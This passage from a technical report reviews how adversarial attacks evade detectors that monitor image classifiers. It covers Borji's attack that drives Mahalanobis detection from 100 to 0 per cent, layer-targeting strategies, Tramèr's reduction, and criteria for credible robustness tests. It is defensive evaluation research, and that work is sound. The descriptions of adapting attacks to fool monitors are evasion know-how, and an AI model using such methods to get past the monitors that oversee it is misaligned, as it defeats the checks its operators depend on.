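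Rojas hoped to leave the attacker "no safe haven", meaning no image within a realistic distance that fools both the classifier and the detector. He tested this with a fully informed version of PGD on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran the same attack on three older detectors, including Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. Only the student–teacher detector remained robust on two of the four datasets, and all the detectors failed on the other two.

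That result is better than those of most activation monitors, but it also means the design doesn't guarantee that fooling the classifier will make it harder to fool the students. The thesis's ordinary PGD attack searches from a single starting point for each image. If the informed version does the same, it may have missed adversarial images that searches from several starting points would have found.

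### Earlier claims of robustness

Many defences have passed their developers' adaptive tests and failed later ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all of which the developers had tried to test against informed attackers. The researchers broke all thirteen by tailoring each attack to the defence. They chose the defences as instructive examples rather than at random, and not all of them were monitors.

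*DLA* (2019), a case closer to this report's subject, detects attacks from activation patterns in a network's fully connected layers. The paper reported better results than related methods under adaptive attack. In the later comparison in *A Few Large Shifts*, its robust accuracy at a 5 per cent false positive rate was 62.6 per cent against small changes and zero against larger ones. *A Few Large Shifts* promotes a rival detector, so its comparison may be biased, but bias is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

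This history is a reason to treat the 2025 results as upper limits on the monitors' robustness. A monitor may be weaker than its developer's own attack shows, because a better attack could lower the figure.

### From 100 per cent detection to zero

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published a striking failure in July 2026. The attack is unusual because it makes a large, visible change to the image and leaves the model's correct answer unchanged. For an image x with label y, it looks for an image x′ such that

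D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

where D is the distance between the two images and f is the model. An ordinary attack does the reverse, keeping the distance small and changing the answer.

The changed CIFAR-10 images look like coloured noise, yet a ResNet-18 still assigns them their original class with almost complete confidence. The adaptive tests used a Euclidean distance of about 12 from the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would shift every colour value by about 55 of 255 levels. In a pilot, five people recognised 85 per cent of clean images but only 9 per cent of images changed by about this distance.

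A monitor meant only to catch model errors could accept these images, because the model's answer still matches the original label. A monitor for OOD or adversarial inputs should flag them. A person who reviewed the frame would not know why the model had reported a truck.

Output monitors flagged none of the images, but a Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer flagged all of them. Its threshold was set for a 5 per cent false positive rate on separate clean images. The same detector flagged 70 per cent of SVHN house numbers and 98 per cent of ordinary PGD attacks.

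Borji then let the attack take the Mahalanobis distance into account. Detection fell from 100 per cent to zero, while the attack still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time and the changes to the images stayed the same size. Giving too much weight to evasion cut the attack's success to as little as 11 per cent, but a wide range of lower weights let the attack succeed and evade detection.

Monitoring another layer helped only temporarily. Borji repeated the attack with detectors on the last hidden layer and on the third of the ResNet's four stages, and it succeeded every time. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector flagged, with thresholds set on separate clean images.

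| Images | Last hidden layer, one covariance for all classes | Last hidden layer, one covariance per class | Third stage | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacker ignores the monitors | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Attacker targets the first detector only | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Attacker targets the first detector and the third stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker considered only the last hidden layer, the third-stage detector still caught 22 per cent of the images, but it caught none once the attacker also considered the third stage. A second layer therefore provided some protection as long as the attacker didn't know about it. The nearest-neighbour detector, which compares the direction of feature vectors, had missed even the unadapted images.

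The detector with a separate covariance for each class caught none of the adapted images when its threshold was set on images that had not been used to fit the covariances. Borji had first set the threshold on the same images used for fitting, and the detector then flagged every adapted image, whatever weight the attacker gave to evasion. But it also flagged 77 per cent of new clean images, so the result was not evidence of robustness. A likely cause of the false alarms is that each covariance was fitted too closely to the images of a single class, so that any new image looked far away.

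Borji found the same evasion on a ResNet-18 trained to resist ordinary attacks and on a small vision transformer. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis detector had caught only 43 per cent of the attack images that had not been adapted to evade it.

This is strong evidence against relying on late-layer distances, but it leaves the question open for early layers. The attack changes images far more than an ordinary attack does, which gives it much more room to evade a monitor, and the adaptive tests used small images. Borji also found that the unadapted attack destroyed texture much faster than edges. An early-layer monitor should detect that easily, and an attacker might struggle to change the image so much while keeping its texture normal. Testing the first stage would show whether that is true. Early-layer monitors are less promising against faint attacks, since a change of one or two brightness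 levels may leave early activations within their normal range even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the monitor.

### Tramèr's reduction

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt very strong detection results. Classifying attacked images correctly has been difficult, and Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2.

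Suppose a model and its monitor are robust up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. This means the monitor accepts a normal image x and the model classifies it correctly, and for any image within 8 levels of x, either the model gives the right answer or the monitor raises an alarm. An attacker changes x by up to 4 levels to produce x̂. The new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of x̂ for an image z that the monitor accepts, and returns the model's answer for z.

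The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within 4 levels of x̂ and the monitor accepts x. The search may find a different input z, but z is also within 4 levels of x̂, so it is within 8 levels of x. Since the monitor accepts z, the model's answer for z must be right.

However, the search takes an impossible amount of computation. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can take nine values within 4 levels of the original, which gives about 10^2,931 images to check, so nobody can use the new classifier. The theorem shows that detection can't be much easier than robust classification if computing time is ignored, but it doesn't rule out a fast robust detector even if no fast robust classifier exists.

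The theorem can still help check claims. Suppose a paper reports that its monitor stops 99 per cent of informed attacks up to 8 levels, with a 1 per cent FPR. If the figures are right, a slow classifier exists that correctly handles about 98 per cent of attacks up to 4 levels. That would be well beyond what published classifiers achieve on CIFAR-10, so a weak test is the more likely explanation. Tramèr applied this check to 13 detectors and found that the claims for 11 implied far more robustness than the best classifiers of the time had.

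The results in *A Few Large Shifts* pass the check. A robust accuracy of 33.7 per cent at 8 levels and a 5 per cent FPR implies that a slow classifier could reach at least about 29 per cent at 4 levels, which is plausible. Passing doesn't confirm the result, because a stronger attack could still lower the reported accuracy.

### What a credible test requires

A test should count an attack as successful only if the model makes an error on an image and the monitor fails to flag it. Reporting the two failure rates separately can be misleading. If half of the attacked images fool only the model and the other half evade only the monitor, both failure rates are 50%, but no attack succeeds.

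The tester has to set the threshold on separate clean images, as Borji's 77 per cent shows. The test should also use an FPR that the application can tolerate, because lowering the FPR makes evasion easier. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the robust accuracy of 33.7 per cent could only stay the same or fall.

A harder problem is showing that the attack was strong enough. When an attack finds nothing, either the monitor is robust or the search was poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a check to distinguish these cases. The check slightly modifies the network so that every test image has an adversarial image within the permitted distance, which a sound attack should find. If the attack fails on the modified network, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

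They applied the check to thirteen published defences. The original tests of eleven defences failed the check, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. To apply the check to a monitor, the tester also has to make sure the planted adversarial image raises no alarm. Otherwise, the attack could find the image and still appear to fail.

A second check on the strength of an informed attack is whether robustness falls as the permitted change grows. It should, because every image allowed under a limit of 2.5 levels is also allowed under a limit of 8, so a larger limit can never hurt a competent attacker. In *A Few Large Shifts*, robustness fell from 75.4 to 33.7 per cent, as expected. If it had risen with the limit, the attack would have been too weak. Rojas wanted his detector to catch more attacks as the changes grew, which is reasonable when attackers don't know about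 the monitor.

The tester should also design the attack around the monitor, try several weights for evasion, and start each search from several points. In Borji's results, the attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time at the heaviest weight, so a tester who tried only that weight might have declared the monitor robust.

If none of 200 attacks succeeds in even a thorough test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

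### Secrecy, query limits and the physical world

Monitors do much better against attackers who don't know about them, so an operator might keep the monitor secret. Secrecy helps most if the attacker doesn't know that a monitor exists or which layers it reads, as the 22 per cent figure in Borji's two-layer test suggests.

Keeping only the monitor's exact parameters secret helps much less. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* trained one detector on each half of a training set. On handwritten digits, 84 per cent of the attacks built against the first detector also beat the second. More confident attacks raised this to 98 per cent but needed larger changes to the images. Borji fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on separate data, and the attack evaded it just as completely as the first. Rojas describes a scheme in which the defender trains many copies of a detector from different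 random starts and uses one the attacker can't predict. These results cast doubt on that scheme too, because the copies may all share the same weakness.

Keeping the model itself secret may help more against some attacks. Borji's large changes depended heavily on the network they were built for. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, only about 10 per cent of the images kept their label on a different network, and none did when the changes were largest. Mumcu and Yilmaz note that ordinary adversarial images transfer better, even between networks with quite different designs.

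How long a monitor stays secret depends on the product. A factory can keep its inspection system in a locked building, but an attacker can buy a car and study its software for months. Replacing the monitor in every car after a leak would also take time, so safety shouldn't depend on keeping the monitor secret.

Query limits slow down an attacker who can only observe the system's responses. If an attack needs 100,000 queries and the system accepts one per second, the attack takes almost 28 hours, and comparing query fingerprints to find similar queries could reveal it sooner. Query limits don't help against an attacker who has a private copy of the system. Visible responses also give attackers information. For example, if a car brakes whenever its monitor raises an alarm, an attacker can see whether each trial patch triggered the alarm. Silently withholding a frame reveals less.

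Physical attacks face other constraints. A printed patch has to fool the model from many distances and angles and under changing light, and an informed attacker must also keep the monitor's score low in all those conditions. A patch that does both in 90 per cent of frames would get through 30 frames in a row only 4 per cent of the time if frames were independent, but much more often in practice because consecutive frames are similar. The attacker may also need only a few frames at the right moment.

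An attacker using a printed patch might also face a trade-off that a digital attack avoids. If the monitor flags dense, strong activations in the first layer, the attacker has to use paler colours and softer edges to avoid detection, which may make the patch less effective. Measuring this loss would require tests with printed patches optimised against a known early-layer monitor. The failures described above all come from digital images, so they are weaker evidence about patches than about altered image files.

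### What a proof of detection covers

A mathematical proof of detection would remove the need to guess how strong the next attack might be. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul et al., October 2026) claims provable detection. Such a proof has to show that, for every image in a stated region, either the model answers correctly or the monitor raises an alarm. Cheng's earlier guarantee for pattern monitors instead rules out alarms on slightly changed training images.

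Such a proof covers only changes within its region. A proof for changes of up to 2 brightness levels covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover changes of 3 levels, or a patch, which can completely change the pixels beneath it. The proof also applies to only one network and threshold, so retraining the network requires a new proof.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the region, because a monitor that flags every image satisfies the definition. Readers therefore need to know the false-alarm rate on new clean images and the share of images for which the proof succeeds. Methods for certifying classifiers also take extra computation and often restrict how complex the model can be, as Rojas notes.

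Tramèr's reduction also applies to proofs. A detector proven to work for changes of up to 8 levels would yield a classifier proven to work for changes of up to 4 levels, though it would be too slow to use. Researchers can therefore compare any claim of a provable detector with the best certified classifiers.

A proof about model errors also doesn't cover tampering that leaves the model's answer unchanged. Borji's images keep their original label, so a monitor could accept all of them without contradicting the proof.
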